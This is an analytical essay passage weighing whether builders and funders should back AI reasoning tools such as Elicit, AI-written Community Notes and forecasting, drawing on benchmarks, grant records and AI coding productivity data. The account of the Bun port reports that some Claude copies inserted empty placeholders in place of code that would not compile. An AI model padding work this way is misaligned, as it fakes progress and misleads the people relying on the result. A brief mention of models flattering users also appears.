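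Comparing Elicit with a general chatbot is a harder test of its value. *Using Artificial Intelligence Tools as Second Reviewers for Data Extraction*, by Helms Andersen, Marcussen and colleagues, found that Elicit and ChatGPT performed about equally well, scoring between 88.8% and 92.2% on measures of accuracy and completeness. The paper reported seven invented items, or 4% of the data, and advised reviewers to choose whichever tool suited their way of working. On that task, most of Elicit's value would have been available without Elicit, so c in the test for a single builder was low.

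Elicit did better in *AstaBench*, a benchmark from Ai2, a research institute that makes a competing tool. Elicit was among the three best tools for answering scientific questions, which all scored about 85% or more. The other commercial research agents did no better than a simple agent with a good language model and a searchable collection of papers. Most of those companies had evidently added little to the answers a good model could already give.

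The test closest to measuring judgement is Elicit's *BioDecisionBench*, published in August 2026. Its 40 tasks come from 26 cases in which people in the life sciences reasoned badly. One case concerns a 2021 study that found cancer patients lived longer if they received immunotherapy earlier in the day. Other researchers then planned at least 13 randomised trials, probably at a cost of tens of millions of dollars. The first trial reported a positive result, but the paper was later retracted.

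In the test, each AI system had to say how to analyse such data before anyone pays for a trial, and its answer was checked against 31 weaknesses that a good analyst should notice. Elicit's agent raised two points that Claude missed. Patients who lived near the hospital were more likely to get early appointments and also found it easier to get care in general, and moving the cut-off for "early" from 3:48 to 3:18 p.m. erased the effect.

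Across all 40 tasks, Elicit's agent scored 76.6%, the two best general models scored 68.7% and 66.3%, and three specialised science tools each scored below 50%. Three AI models graded the answers. Elicit wrote the tasks with the help of drug researchers and executives, and built the agent around the kinds of reasoning error it thinks cause most mistakes in drug development. One model drafts an answer, a second checks the draft for those errors and criticises it, and the first then revises it. In preliminary runs without the criticism step, Elicit's agent had no lead.

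An eight-point advantage on a company's own test is encouraging, but the test measures only the software's performance. To test whether the tool improves people's judgement, researchers could give it to half of a group of drug developers, ask all of them whether to fund a trial, and compare their decisions with what experts later concluded.

### Decisions at drug companies

In August 2026 Elicit published six accounts of unnamed customers who use its agent for important decisions. A clinical director at one of the five largest drug companies uses it to help choose which outcomes a vaccine study should measure, and says it cuts literature research from weeks to days. A commercial manager uses it to help decide which diseases a drug should target. None of the accounts describes a choice that the customer would have made differently without Elicit, though some of the decisions may have turned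 out better because of it.

Elicit argues that its immunotherapy analysis might have convinced researchers to spend the money on more promising trials. But it ran the analysis five years after the original study, and it doesn't report that anyone changed their plans.

Secrecy explains some of this. Drug companies have good reason not to reveal why they abandoned a treatment, and governments have even more reason not to reveal what shaped their advice on AI, so Elicit could have had more influence than it can describe. But its founders don't suggest that it has had such influence on AI policy. The investor update, written for readers the company wants to impress, lists national agencies and leading AI companies among the places it still needs to reach. Stuhlmüller said in June that "all the big decisions are still coming up". Elicit's *Will We Get Wise Enough Fast Enough?* (2025), based on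 a conference talk, treats it as an open question whether anyone can build such tools quickly enough to matter.

### AI-written notes on X

X publishes its Community Notes data and scoring code, so outsiders can check the project's record much more easily than Elicit's. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) proposed letting AI models write notes for people to rate, and X opened the system to outside developers that September.

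Before a developer's program can publish notes, X checks its latest 50 practice notes for working links, abuse, and whether they address the post's claims without adding opinions. After that, the number of notes it can publish depends on its "hit rate", the share of its notes that raters accept minus the share they reject. A rate of 10% allows 50 notes a day, and a rate of 20% allows 500. On average, raters accept 10.4% of a person's notes and reject 9.0%, a hit rate of 1.4%, so a program has to do much better than the average person to publish on a large scale.

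Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026) report in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* what happened to the 65 accounts that tried to qualify. Thirteen never submitted 50 practice notes, five failed the check on opinions and claims, and 15 qualified but never published anything. The other 32 published notes, and 19 of those accounts, fewer than a third of the original 65, are still active. Most of the developers who dropped out therefore did so by choice rather than because they failed on quality, and some may just have been experimenting. X's own team runs several of the 65 accounts.

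Li and Bakker, two researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, ran one of the outside programs for three months. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026) compares the program's 1,614 notes with 1,332 that people wrote on the same posts. People did better in the simplest comparison, as X displayed 18% of their notes and 13% of the program's.

That comparison is biased against the program. X gave AI writers access to a post only after enough users had flagged it, so on posts with both kinds of note, 66% of the human notes came first. Earlier notes collect more ratings, and X's formula pulls the scores of notes with few ratings towards zero. Li and Bakker therefore also looked at individual ratings, which count as 1 for helpful, 0.5 for somewhat helpful and 0 for unhelpful. Among politically moderate raters, the program's notes scored about 0.10 higher than the human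 notes' average of 0.785. The advantage was smaller among raters with stronger political leanings, especially on the right.

They then recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post. The program still scored higher, 0.21 to 0.18. Its notes were also slightly more likely to be displayed, but that difference was small enough to be due to chance. The program did best on posts about health and conspiracy theories, and had little or no advantage on posts about AI-generated content.

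This is better evidence than a company's benchmark, because thousands of ordinary users gave the ratings outside a laboratory. But it shows that readers with different politics liked the notes, which isn't quite the same as showing that the notes were true or made readers' beliefs more accurate. Li and Bakker also designed the program they tested.

Community Notes has changed what people do on X. Miller and colleagues cite one study in which reposts fell by 46% after a note appeared, and another in which notes roughly doubled the odds that authors would delete a misleading post. Those studies examined Community Notes in general, so the effect of AI-written notes could be larger or smaller. If it is similar, the programs have changed a very large number of small decisions. For someone who wants to prevent an AI catastrophe, the benefit depends on whether less misinformation on X leads governments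 to make better decisions about AI, which is much less certain.

The largest program belongs to X. In June 2026 the Community Writer, built by the Community Notes team at SpaceXAI, produced 52% of the notes X displayed. The number of notes displayed each day has risen by 86% since AI writers arrived, though this figure compares two dates a year apart and other things may also have changed. 42% of the posts that received a helpful note in June had only AI-written ones. Miller and colleagues treat this as an addition to human coverage, but some of those posts would probably have received a human note if an AI had not written one first.

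Within a year after X opened its system to everyone, its own team was supplying most of the displayed notes, which may discourage independent developers.

### The 2025 fellowship

The Future of Life Foundation ran its fellowship on AI for human reasoning from July to October 2025 and described it as something between a research fellowship and a start-up incubator. It wanted fellows to explore useful applications, build roadmaps and prototypes, and then present them to funders.

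Twelve weeks is long enough to make a prototype and show it to a few people, but not to build up regular users, and a serious test of judgement could take that long by itself. The fellowship should therefore be judged by which projects were still running a year later and who was using them. The attrition among developers on X suggests that many prototypes will not be developed further. The fellows may be more likely to continue, because the foundation chose them, paid them and offered some of them more support afterwards, whereas the developers on X needed only an account.

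The Future of Life Foundation's job notice, *AI for Human Reasoning Fellowship*, was open to professionals, entrepreneurs and people early in their careers, from anywhere in the world. Any alignment researcher who joined gave up twelve weeks of alignment research, or several years if the project became an organisation.

### What product skill contributed

Product skill made the biggest visible difference at X. The Community Writer's designers realised that raters' attention was the scarce resource. A note effectively needs at least 10 ratings before X can display it, and more than half of all undecided notes have fewer. The designers therefore trained a model to predict which posts were likely to end up with a helpful note, so that the program would not waste ratings on the rest. If a post looks unpromising at first, the program can try again 45 minutes later, when users may have added suggestions.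 Another model uses early ratings to find and delete notes that are likely to fail.

The Community Writer produced 52% of the displayed notes using 22% of the ratings, which is nearly four times as many displayed notes per rating as all other writers combined. Good engineers and product managers think this way, but a brilliant forecaster or policy researcher might not.

The team also had a version of the Grok model with extra training on Community Notes data, while X's terms forbid developers to train or fine-tune a foundation model on X's content. Its inside knowledge of the system was another advantage, although its program used the same public interface and had the same quotas as other developers' programs. Forethought expects this kind of advantage to grow, because the companies and governments with the most advanced models will be best placed to build reasoning tools with them when AI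 becomes powerful enough to transform society.

Li and Bakker, two academics working without a product company, developed and refined a fact-checking program over about a month. People preferred its notes to those of human writers, but late access to posts held it back. If a team that small can do this, the ability to make a working fact-checker is probably not very scarce.

Elicit needed a wider mix of skills. Its engineers made sure the agent applies the same process to thousands of papers, which a general chatbot doesn't guarantee. Its advantage on drug decisions depended on the criticism step, which required knowing how people in that field go wrong. Elicit's progress also depended heavily on better models from other companies. In two years it went from finding and summarising papers to letting an agent carry out a whole research project. Stuhlmüller said the agent had redone the analysis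 in one of his old papers in about ten minutes. Nobody can say how much of the growth in users came from Elicit's design and how much from the better models.

By April 2026 Elicit had held more than 500 conversations with leading drug companies and outside advisers. Getting this kind of access is work for a founder more than for a web developer. A founder who already knows people in government might gain access to the important decisions sooner than Elicit has.

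### The missing comparison

These records overrepresent successes, as the published advice does, and Elicit chooses which customers to describe. X's count of abandoned accounts is valuable because it includes failures. Without similar figures for other tools, a builder who looks only at Elicit will overestimate the chance of reaching hundreds of thousands of users.

The value Elicit has created so far is a rough guide to T, but A, what its founders would have achieved in alignment, remains a guess. Ought's staff might have produced important research if they had never built a product, or they might have spent those years on an approach that the large AI companies ignored.

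The fellowship could supply some of the missing evidence if the foundation followed the applicants it narrowly accepted and those it narrowly rejected. After two years, it could record what each applicant had built, who used it, and how many in each group had gone into alignment or governance. The groups would be small, and the rejected applicants might be slightly weaker. But comparing them would show whether the programme had created reasoning tools that would not otherwise exist, and how many of its builders would otherwise have worked on alignment.

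## Funders' decisions: does money have a comparative advantage?

The argument from fit is weaker for funders than for builders, because money is easier to redirect than skills. A web designer would need time to become a good alignment researcher, but the foundation that pays the designer could quickly start paying an alignment researcher instead. A software founder's donation also buys as many hours of a policy analyst's time as a retired diplomat's donation of the same size. A funder who claims to be specially suited to AI reasoning tools therefore has to show that they contribute something besides money.

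### What can come with the money

A funder's comparative advantage might come from its judgement about products, its ability to invest in companies, its access to computing power or users, its speed, or restrictions that the law or a donor places on its money.

An investor who has watched hundreds of software companies succeed or fail may be good at guessing which fact-checker people will use. EA Funds argues that most individual donors should still give through a fund, because a fund's staff hear about more small projects, have seen thousands of applications and can check them more efficiently. Donors on their own tend to support the projects that are easiest to find, which often need the money least. EA Funds makes an exception for well-informed donors with good connections, which may include technology investors when they fund software. But investors learn to look for products that customers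 will pay for, and other investors are likely to back those too. In the test for a single builder, such tools may have a high T but a low c, because much of their value would have come anyway. An investor's product judgement is more useful against AI risk if it extends to tools with important users and little revenue, such as a forecasting service for a ministry.

Some funders can buy shares as well as make grants, which matters because Elicit and many other toolmakers are companies. Grantmakers often find it awkward to fund companies. The Long-Term Future Fund, which made small grants to speculative projects, closed in August 2026. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a regularly updated digest of AI safety funders, reports that the fund's outgoing managers partly blamed institutional friction over grants to companies, individuals and projects close to policy. Halcyon Futures,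 by contrast, helps start organisations in AI safety and security and invests up to $5 million in a company, sometimes much more. Coefficient Giving also invests, but by default it donates its shares in AI and biosecurity companies to the Against Malaria Foundation to keep its policy grants free of financial interest.

Funders can invest in companies that work on AI security and monitoring, as well as in those that build reasoning tools. The option to invest settles the choice only when the money has to be invested. A venture capitalist who owes clients a return can't give the clients' money to an alignment nonprofit. If that money didn't go to a forecasting company, it would go to some other start-up, so backing the forecasting company takes no money from alignment research. The venture capitalist's own savings, however, could go to the nonprofit.

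Computing power may become more important. Forethought expects it to limit who can build strong reasoning tools, and wants to interest wealthy, socially motivated funders now so that the tools arrive sooner and in safer hands. Yet the same chips can run alignment experiments. In October 2026 Nvidia committed computing power that it valued at $250 million over five years to British research on the safety and security of AI agents. Users are harder to redirect to alignment work. A company such as X can show a correction to millions of readers, which helps a fact-checker far more than a team studying how models deceive. Few philanthropic funders have that kind of reach.

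A quick funding decision helps a tool whose value depends on arriving before a commercial rival. In the earlier example, a forecasting tool has a six-month lead and stays useful for 24 months. If a funder takes two months longer than necessary to decide, the builder's share of the value falls from 6/24 to 4/24. BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that also makes grants, takes five days on average to decide on grants of up to $20,000. But it funds AI safety and biosecurity projects in general, and an alignment researcher about to accept another job needs a quick answer just as much.

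Restrictions on money can rule out some alternatives to reasoning tools, but they make reasoning tools the right choice only if they rule out every better option. In October 2026 Anthropic said it would put 5% of its shares into a public benefit fund if stockholders approve. *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans* (Pollard and Grantham-Philips, 2026) reports that the fund will not support lobbying or political giving. That excludes much of the advocacy that AI safety leaders, surveyed in February, most wanted to expand, but it doesn't exclude alignment research. Grantmakers can also restrict whose money they take. The Astralis Foundation, which supports AI governance in Europe and Asia, refuses money from the major AI companies and their employees, so an Anthropic engineer who wants to pay for that work has to do it some other way.

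### A technology investor with $1 million

Suppose a technology investor has $1 million to give away and is 50% better than the average donor at picking reasoning tools. The numbers below are invented and measure how much good the money would do.

| Use of the $1 million | Good done |
| --- | --- |
| Reasoning tools that an average donor picks | 10 |
| Reasoning tools that the investor picks | 15 |
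| Alignment projects that the investor picks | 8 |
| Alignment projects that a specialist grantmaker picks | 20 |

If the investor had to choose every project personally, funding tools would do 15 units of good and funding alignment would do 8. But the investor can give the money to the specialist and do 20 units of good without knowing anything about alignment. Builders can't hand over their working time in the same way, because a specialist can't use a builder's design talent to do alignment research.

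Now consider a case where the other numbers stay the same, but the specialist has already funded its strongest applicants and another $1 million there would do 12 units of good. The investor should choose the tools, which would do 15. The investor's skill is the same in both cases, but the marginal value of the specialist's money, meaning the value of the next dollar rather than the average dollar, is different. An investor can ask the grantmaker what it would do with another $1 million and which of those projects would otherwise go unfunded.

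The figure of 15 units also holds only if nobody else would have paid for the tools. If other investors would have supplied half of the tools' value anyway, the investor's contribution falls to 7.5 units, which is less than the specialist offers in either case.

The investor can also use their judgement in one field and give their money to another. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, one of the larger funders of AI safety, has around 40 people who can each approve quick grants from a budget of $400,000 to $500,000 of other people's money. An investor who is good at spotting software could choose tools for a fund like that and still give their own $1 million to alignment. Andreas Stuhlmüller has done something similar. He works on Elicit, but the launch announcement for Lightcone Commons, a pooled round of grants for various AI safety projects, listed him as a donor of about $100,000.

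An investor who knows many founders may contribute more by giving time than money. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) describes grantmakers' time as scarce. Creating a new organisation takes far more work per dollar at the start than giving more to an existing one, though it can produce better results later. Many of the funder's best grants became possible only after its staff had recruited a founder or practically built the organisation. A technology investor may be unusually good at recruiting founders and building organisations, but alignment and governance need new organisations too.

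### Coefficient Giving's call for proposals

Coefficient Giving planned to give $8 million to $10 million in total through its *Request for Proposals* on AI for forecasting and sound reasoning, typically in grants of $100,000 to $1 million. At $400,000 each, that would have paid for 20 to 25 projects. The money was for forecasting systems and work on "sound reasoning", which included fact-checkers, programs that trace a claim to its origin, and tests of whether AI models are truthful and consistent. Coefficient Giving was more confident about forecasting and expected to fund more of it.

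The funder expected that, even without its money, companies would stop their models from inventing court cases, because customers notice and complain. It was less hopeful that they would fix subtler faults such as flattery, which can make users happier while making their reasoning worse. It also worried that better forecasting tools might speed up AI development, but thought the benefits outweighed this risk because the sums were modest and the tasks were far from the core of the models.

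In its criteria for applicants, Coefficient Giving counted a record of developing or marketing widely used products as relevant experience, along with work in machine learning, academia or forecasting. It thought people with substantial software experience might submit some of the best proposals on sound reasoning, and it didn't require applicants to have worked on catastrophic risks. This supports the claim that builders' skills are useful for work on AI reasoning tools, though product experience was only one of several ways to qualify.

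Two other criteria would have put many builders at a disadvantage. Coefficient Giving preferred nonprofits and held individuals and companies to a higher standard, which would have applied to any founder who wanted to follow Elicit in going commercial. It also gave credit for experience with people who make high-stakes decisions, or for evidence that such people wanted the product, and few web developers have either. The funder hoped to support experiments on how much better informed people are after using an AI model, which is close to the test that Elicit's record lacks.

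Applications closed in early February 2026. On February 25, Coefficient Giving announced that it was winding down its Forecasting Fund. It said it would finish evaluating the proposals it had received but expected to support fewer projects than originally announced. The fund became inactive on March 30, but Coefficient Giving continues to make key forecasting grants through other funds, such as Navigating Transformative AI.

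Neither notice gives a reason for the closure, so it can't be read as a judgment on reasoning tools or the people who applied to build them. A strong forecasting project could still get a grant from Coefficient Giving, but it would compete with other work on AI. The March notice mentions only forecasting, so the prospects for fact-checkers and tools that analyse arguments are less clear.

### Did $100 million of forecasting grants achieve anything?

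In *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It*, Marcus Abramovitch (2026) argues that effective altruists have spent nearly $100 million on forecasting and have too little to show for it. He argues this even though he would gain status if forecasting turned out to be useful. He was the top-ranked forecaster on Manifold for about a year and has won a five-figure sum on Polymarket, where people bet real money on events. He also has some experience of choosing grants, as he leads a $500,000 programme on Manifund.

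Abramovitch's main complaint is that enthusiasts start with a tool and then look for a problem it might solve, as people did with blockchains. If forecasts were valuable, he argues, most of the money would go to teams of forecasters or to markets on important questions. Funders have instead paid for platforms, tournaments and software. The usual defence of speculative grants is that a few huge successes make up for many failures, but funders who rely on it must also stop when the successes don't come. Donors to other causes can point to hens that no longer live in cages or children who didn't die of malaria, but Abramovitch found little evidence that forecasts had led to demonstrably better decisions. He suspects that funding continues because forecasting is an enjoyable game that feels like useful work.

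His total is rough. He added up figures from the funder's published spreadsheets, and agreed to make a correction after a commenter from the Swift Centre, which advises organisations on forecasting, pointed out that it had never received the millions he attributed to it. Another commenter guessed that forecasting took perhaps $10 million a year from budgets for AI and the long-term future, and only if one counted projects such as METR, which measures what AI models can do. This commenter also objected to the comparison with hens and malaria, because most of the forecasting money was never likely to go to those causes. Donors who disagree about what matters most keep separate budgets, even though money can in principle pay for anything, so the fairer comparison is with other AI safety grants.

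The chief executive of the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs studies and tournaments, shared many of Abramovitch's concerns but was more optimistic. According to this reply, the institute has informed AI companies' policies on handling more capable models, advised senior US national security officials and supported research at British and American agencies, though most of the details are confidential. The chief executive thought that forecasting research should compare well with think tanks and organisations that publish data, whose influence is also diffuse and hard to measure. The chief executive added that the institute was only a little over three years old and that AI might soon make good forecasts more than 100 times cheaper.

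In one public example, forecasters in a tournament predicted that AI models would soon reach top marks on most existing benchmarks, which partly inspired Coefficient Giving to invite proposals for better benchmarks. This was a real decision that can be traced to a forecast, but it is a small return on so much money, and the funder already believed in forecasting. The confidential examples may be much more important, but nobody outside can check them. The institute also needs grants to continue, though its chief executive declared that interest and volunteered several failings, including that experts and the best generalist forecasters had often underestimated how fast AI would improve.

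Other commenters thought the money had gone to the wrong kind of forecasting. The commenter from the Swift Centre, which was advising a British minister's team at the time, agreed that funders had wasted most of it on platforms and research, but said hardly anyone had paid for help with actual decisions. A grantmaker at Founders Pledge, which advises donors, saw little point in making forecasts more precise, because no important institution would act differently on 63% than on 65%. This grantmaker had recently investigated a grant to start a forecasting practice at a security think tank. Almost everyone the grantmaker consulted valued the work behind a forecast, such as finding good questions and exposing disagreements, more than the final number.

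Some of this criticism applies to any reasoning tool. Fact-checkers and research assistants can also be built before anyone has identified a need for them, and the company Elicit hasn't yet named a major decision about AI that its tool changed. In one respect forecasting should have been the easiest case, because forecasts can be scored against what happens. If funders still struggle to show that accurate forecasts improve decisions, they will find it harder to show this for a tool meant to clarify moral arguments, because people disagree about the right answers.

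Other parts carry over less well. Most of the grants that Abramovitch attacks paid people to make forecasts or funded websites where they could do so, and AI changes the cost of both. Fact-checking can also work without a minister's attention or a change in any institution's procedures, since people on X repost a misleading claim less once a note appears beneath it. AI research assistants face a market test that grant-funded platforms mostly escaped, because a drug company that gets nothing from Elicit can stop paying. The disappointing record of forecasting platforms is therefore a reason to ask tool builders who will use their products and for which decisions, but a poor reason to refuse them all. These differences don't show that the products reduce the risk from AI.

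### Too little money or too few organisations

In 2024, people who wanted to build reasoning tools complained that money was the bottleneck. Todd (2024) had promoted such projects that May in *Project idea*, but they still needed money for salaries. Alignment also lacked money. Coefficient Giving concluded in early 2025 that technical safety research now had useful directions to pursue and mainly lacked funding and talent.

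EA Funds took a different approach in August 2026, when it replaced the Long-Term Future Fund with the Transformative AI Fund. It expects a lot of philanthropic money to arrive soon and thinks the field has too few organisations to spend it. The new fund therefore makes early grants, typically below $150,000 and rarely above $300,000, mostly for technical safety and governance, though it also supports forecasting. EA Funds argues that more people will try to start organisations if they don't first have to spend months looking for money. It expects most of these grants to achieve little, but a few to achieve enough to justify the others.

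The expected money comes from AI companies. Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* cites an estimate by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe that the stock-market listings of Anthropic and OpenAI could create $370 billion in charitable assets. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy. Stan (2026) points out in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that that is a projection from a model and depends on both listings. Anthropic's seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity, according to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*. The company has also promised 5% of its shares, which would be worth about $50 billion at the valuation of nearly $1 trillion it reached earlier in 2026.

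Nobody knows how much of this will go to AI safety. Anthropic has said little about whom its fund will support. The July version of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) noted that, apart from the OpenAI Foundation, the big funders had all been in the field for a long time. Public concern about AI had not yet produced many large new donors.

There is also evidence that small projects were still short of money in the summer of 2026. A new programme, grantmaking.ai, had $1 million to give out and received 581 applications. Its reviewers endorsed 91 of them, but only 33 got money. Some of the other applicants may have found funding elsewhere. Still, if the field were short of organisations to fund, fewer endorsed projects would probably have gone without a grant. Berger also wrote in March that funding fell well short of the opportunities across Coefficient Giving's causes, which include global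 health as well as AI.

These observations are consistent if what is in short supply depends on the size of the grant. A person with a prototype may struggle to find $30,000, while a large foundation struggles to find anyone who can sensibly spend $30 million. EA Funds is trying to help small applicants become ones who can use large grants. It started with only about $1 million of its own and is trying to raise more, so it has an interest in persuading donors that early grants are urgent. By November it had not published any grants from the new fund, so its approach can't yet be judged by results.

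If the money arrives before there are enough organisations to fund, the investor in the worked example will move from the first case towards the second. Alignment grantmakers will fund their best applicants, and the next $1 million will do less good there. That strengthens the case for funding reasoning tools, but only for a donor who can find good ones that others have missed, because tools need founders too. A donor with no special knowledge could easily end up offering another $1 million to the same few teams that other donors are already trying to fund.

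### Who pays for reasoning tools now

Much of the money for reasoning tools comes from businesses. Elicit's 2025 investment round raised more than twice what Coefficient Giving planned for its entire call. X runs the largest program that writes Community Notes. Prediction markets have attracted far more money. Kalshi and Polymarket have each raised billions of dollars, although most of their customers bet on things such as sport.

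Philanthropic support is scattered. Coefficient Giving still pays for some forecasting, and the Transformative AI Fund is open to funding it. The Future of Life Foundation paid the fellows on its 2025 programme. The Cosmos Institute and the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a free-speech group, make grants for AI and truth-seeking. *Introducing the First Cohort of AI x Truth-Seeking Grant Winners* lists a tool that detects censorship by comparing the answers of different AI models, and a public ranking of models by intellectual honesty. The second group, listed in the Cosmos Institute's *AI x Truth-Seeking Grant Winners*, includes an app that prompts people to question their own arguments and a program that turns arguments into interactive diagrams. Several of the winners are engineers. Lightcone Commons, a general AI safety pool, also funds such work, and decided in 2026 to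 give $275,000 to Manifold's prediction market.

Alignment and governance receive much more funding than AI reasoning tools. FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, secured over $30 million in commitments during 2025 (*FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*). UK AISI's Alignment Project has £27 million. Governance funding has also grown sharply since the release of ChatGPT, according to *A Genealogy of AI Safety*.

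| Recipient or funder | Purpose | Amount |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Coefficient Giving's call for proposals | Forecasting and sound reasoning | $8–10 million planned, before the cut in the number of projects |
| Coefficient Giving's Forecasting Fund | Forecasting research, platforms and tools | $15.9 million in 2025, by a forum commenter's count |
| FAR.AI | AI safety research | Over $30 million committed in 2025 |
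| Coefficient Giving's technical safety team | Alignment and related research | $157 million in 2025, up from $46 million in 2024 |
| The 13 funders that Manifund tracks | AI safety, including governance | About $570 million in 2025 and $1.85 billion expected in 2026 |

The last row adds up Manifund's estimates for each funder. It counts some money twice because funders give to one another, and two of the 13 have no figure for 2025, but the difference in scale is still clear. The Forecasting Fund's 2025 grants, much of which went to human forecasting rather than AI tools, came to less than 3% of that year's AI safety total. The entire planned call would have added about half a percent to the AI safety funding that Manifund expects for 2026.

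At present, then, the objection that reasoning tools deprive alignment and governance of philanthropic money is weak. It could become serious if funders extended Forethought's advice about people to money and moved 30% of their budgets to these tools, which would be more than $500 million a year. No funder has proposed anything like this.

A small share of the money doesn't prove that funders neglect the tools, either. Companies and customers pay for many of them, while almost nobody outside the AI companies buys alignment research for its own sake. There may also be few good projects to fund. Berger writes that Coefficient Giving has traditionally tried to equalise marginal returns, which means moving money between causes until an extra dollar does the same good in each. A funder that did this perfectly could still give forecasting 3% and alignment 97%. In practice nobody can measure these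 returns well enough to do it. Berger also wants his staff to put less effort into such comparisons and more into building organisations that don't yet exist.

Forethought suggests that organisations with good incentives but modest budgets could publicly evaluate other people's reasoning tools instead of building their own. A company has little reason to pay for a trial that might show its product makes users more confident but no better informed. A donor with a small budget could pay for one, and the results would help investors, ministries and other donors decide which tools to fund or buy.

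## Productivity evidence: builders' advantage when AI writes the software

Software skills are worth less to a field once everyone can make software. Coding agents, AI programs that write and run code with little supervision, already do much of what web developers used to do. A builder choosing between a reasoning tool and another job therefore has to guess how long their advantage will last. The best measurements cover tasks whose answers a computer can check, but much less is known about design, user research and winning customers, which may matter more for reasoning tools.

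### How long a task AI can complete

The evaluation organisation METR gives models a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and times skilled people on the same work. A model's 50% time horizon is how long skilled people take on tasks that the model completes half the time. In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported that public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, horizons would grow tenfold in a year, and by November 2027 models would complete half of the tasks that take a person nearly seven 40-hour weeks.

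Even specialists have trouble predicting time horizons more than a few months ahead. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) recalled guessing in January that the longest horizon would be about 24 hours at the end of the year. Within two months, METR estimated one new model's horizon at about 12 hours (95% confidence interval: 5.3 to 66 hours), and she thought her forecast was much too conservative. November's figure of 27 hours is close to her original guess, but it was measured on harder tasks.

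The trend in time horizons is more reliable than their exact lengths. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, repeated the analysis allowing for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. The uncertainty about human times is large for long tasks. METR (2026) had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in its January set, and estimated the times for the rest.

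Equal multiples of human time also don't represent equal steps in ability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks get little harder for AI between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Raising AI's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

Agents do worse on the jobs that employees give them. *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (The Rundown AI, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents complete 46% of delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. The success rate varies widely by type of task. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a trained model.

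Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what AI can do at work. He estimated that the best models in September had a horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% success on benchmarks, 133 times the horizon of about 12 minutes in OpenAI's internal work. The ratio was 33 when he compared the same models on both measures. He inferred the benchmark horizons from a separate index of AI ability, and some of the tasks delegated to AI in OpenAI's internal work may have been impossible for anyone. But product work involves vague requests and unfamiliar code, so it probably resembles those delegated tasks more than a benchmark.

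### One engineer and 64 agents

The port of Bun is an unusually well-documented example of what AI agents can do on a large project. Bun runs and packages JavaScript code and has more than 22 million downloads a month. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wanted to move it from the programming language Zig to Rust, which rejects many of the memory errors that had made Bun crash. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how he supervised the work.

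Sumner first spent about three hours with Claude working out how to express Zig's patterns in Rust, then tried the method on three of the 1,448 files. Up to about 64 copies of Claude worked at once. One copy wrote code, two others looked for mistakes in it without seeing the first one's reasoning, and a fourth made the corrections. Early on, some copies undid each other's changes. Later, others put empty placeholders in place of code that wouldn't compile. Sumner mostly dealt with such problems by changing the copies' instructions instead of repairing the code himself.

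After 11 days the agents had translated 535,496 lines, and the new version passed every test on all six platforms. The team later found and fixed 19 faults that the port had introduced. Sumner put the cost at about $165,000 at list prices and guessed that three engineers who knew the code would have needed a year. Nobody did the job by hand for comparison, and Anthropic also owns Bun. An outsider, Willison (2026), inspected his own copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding program, and found signs that it ran on the new version.

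The port met a very clear standard, which was to pass the old program's tests. Those tests made more than a million checks and didn't depend on the programming language. Bun already had users, and its team knew what the program should do. The makers of a new reasoning tool usually have none of these advantages, and no automatic tests can measure whether a minister understood a question better after using it.

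Sumner also knew the program extremely well because he had written the first version alone in a year. His experience shows that AI can greatly multiply an expert's output on a well-specified job. It's weaker evidence that a newcomer could do the same, or that agents can work out what to build.

### Where models still fall short

Sean Goedecke, a software engineer, thinks engineers should ask what they add beyond what a model would do in their place. This is R in the test for a single builder, with a machine as the replacement. In *You have to beat the models at something*, he says that models still couldn't make working changes to large programs at the start of 2026 but now can. He expects deep familiarity with a particular system and clear technical writing to last longer as advantages.

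In his view, agents now make the mistakes of a clever newcomer. They rewrite something that already exists elsewhere in the program, or add elaborate protection against failures that never happen. He doubts that a second AI reviewer helps, because it lacks the same background knowledge. Sumner's reviewers did catch serious faults, but they had detailed rules to follow and the team had the original program to compare against. For a reasoning tool, the knowledge agents lack is often about users, such as which official reads a forecast and what that person can do about it. A builder who has worked with a ministry may have that knowledge, which would make them harder to replace than an equally good programmer who hasn't.

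METR has tested a few tasks that are closer to making reasoning tools. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when models designed new tests of AI ability, METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Makers of reasoning tools need both abilities because they have to test their products and often judge arguments. METR rated some newer models borderline acceptable at designing tests, up from clearly inadequate a year earlier. One of its researchers expects trends in such work to remain hard to establish.

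None of these measurements covers interface design, user interviews or persuading an organisation to adopt a product. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a recent acceleration in areas such as programming and mathematics, where developers can train models on answers that are easy to verify. That acceleration may not extend to work that is harder to check, such as these skills. Elicit also expects AI to progress more slowly at building customer relationships. These skills will plausibly stay scarce for longer than coding, but nobody has measured how much longer.

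### From writing software to winning trust

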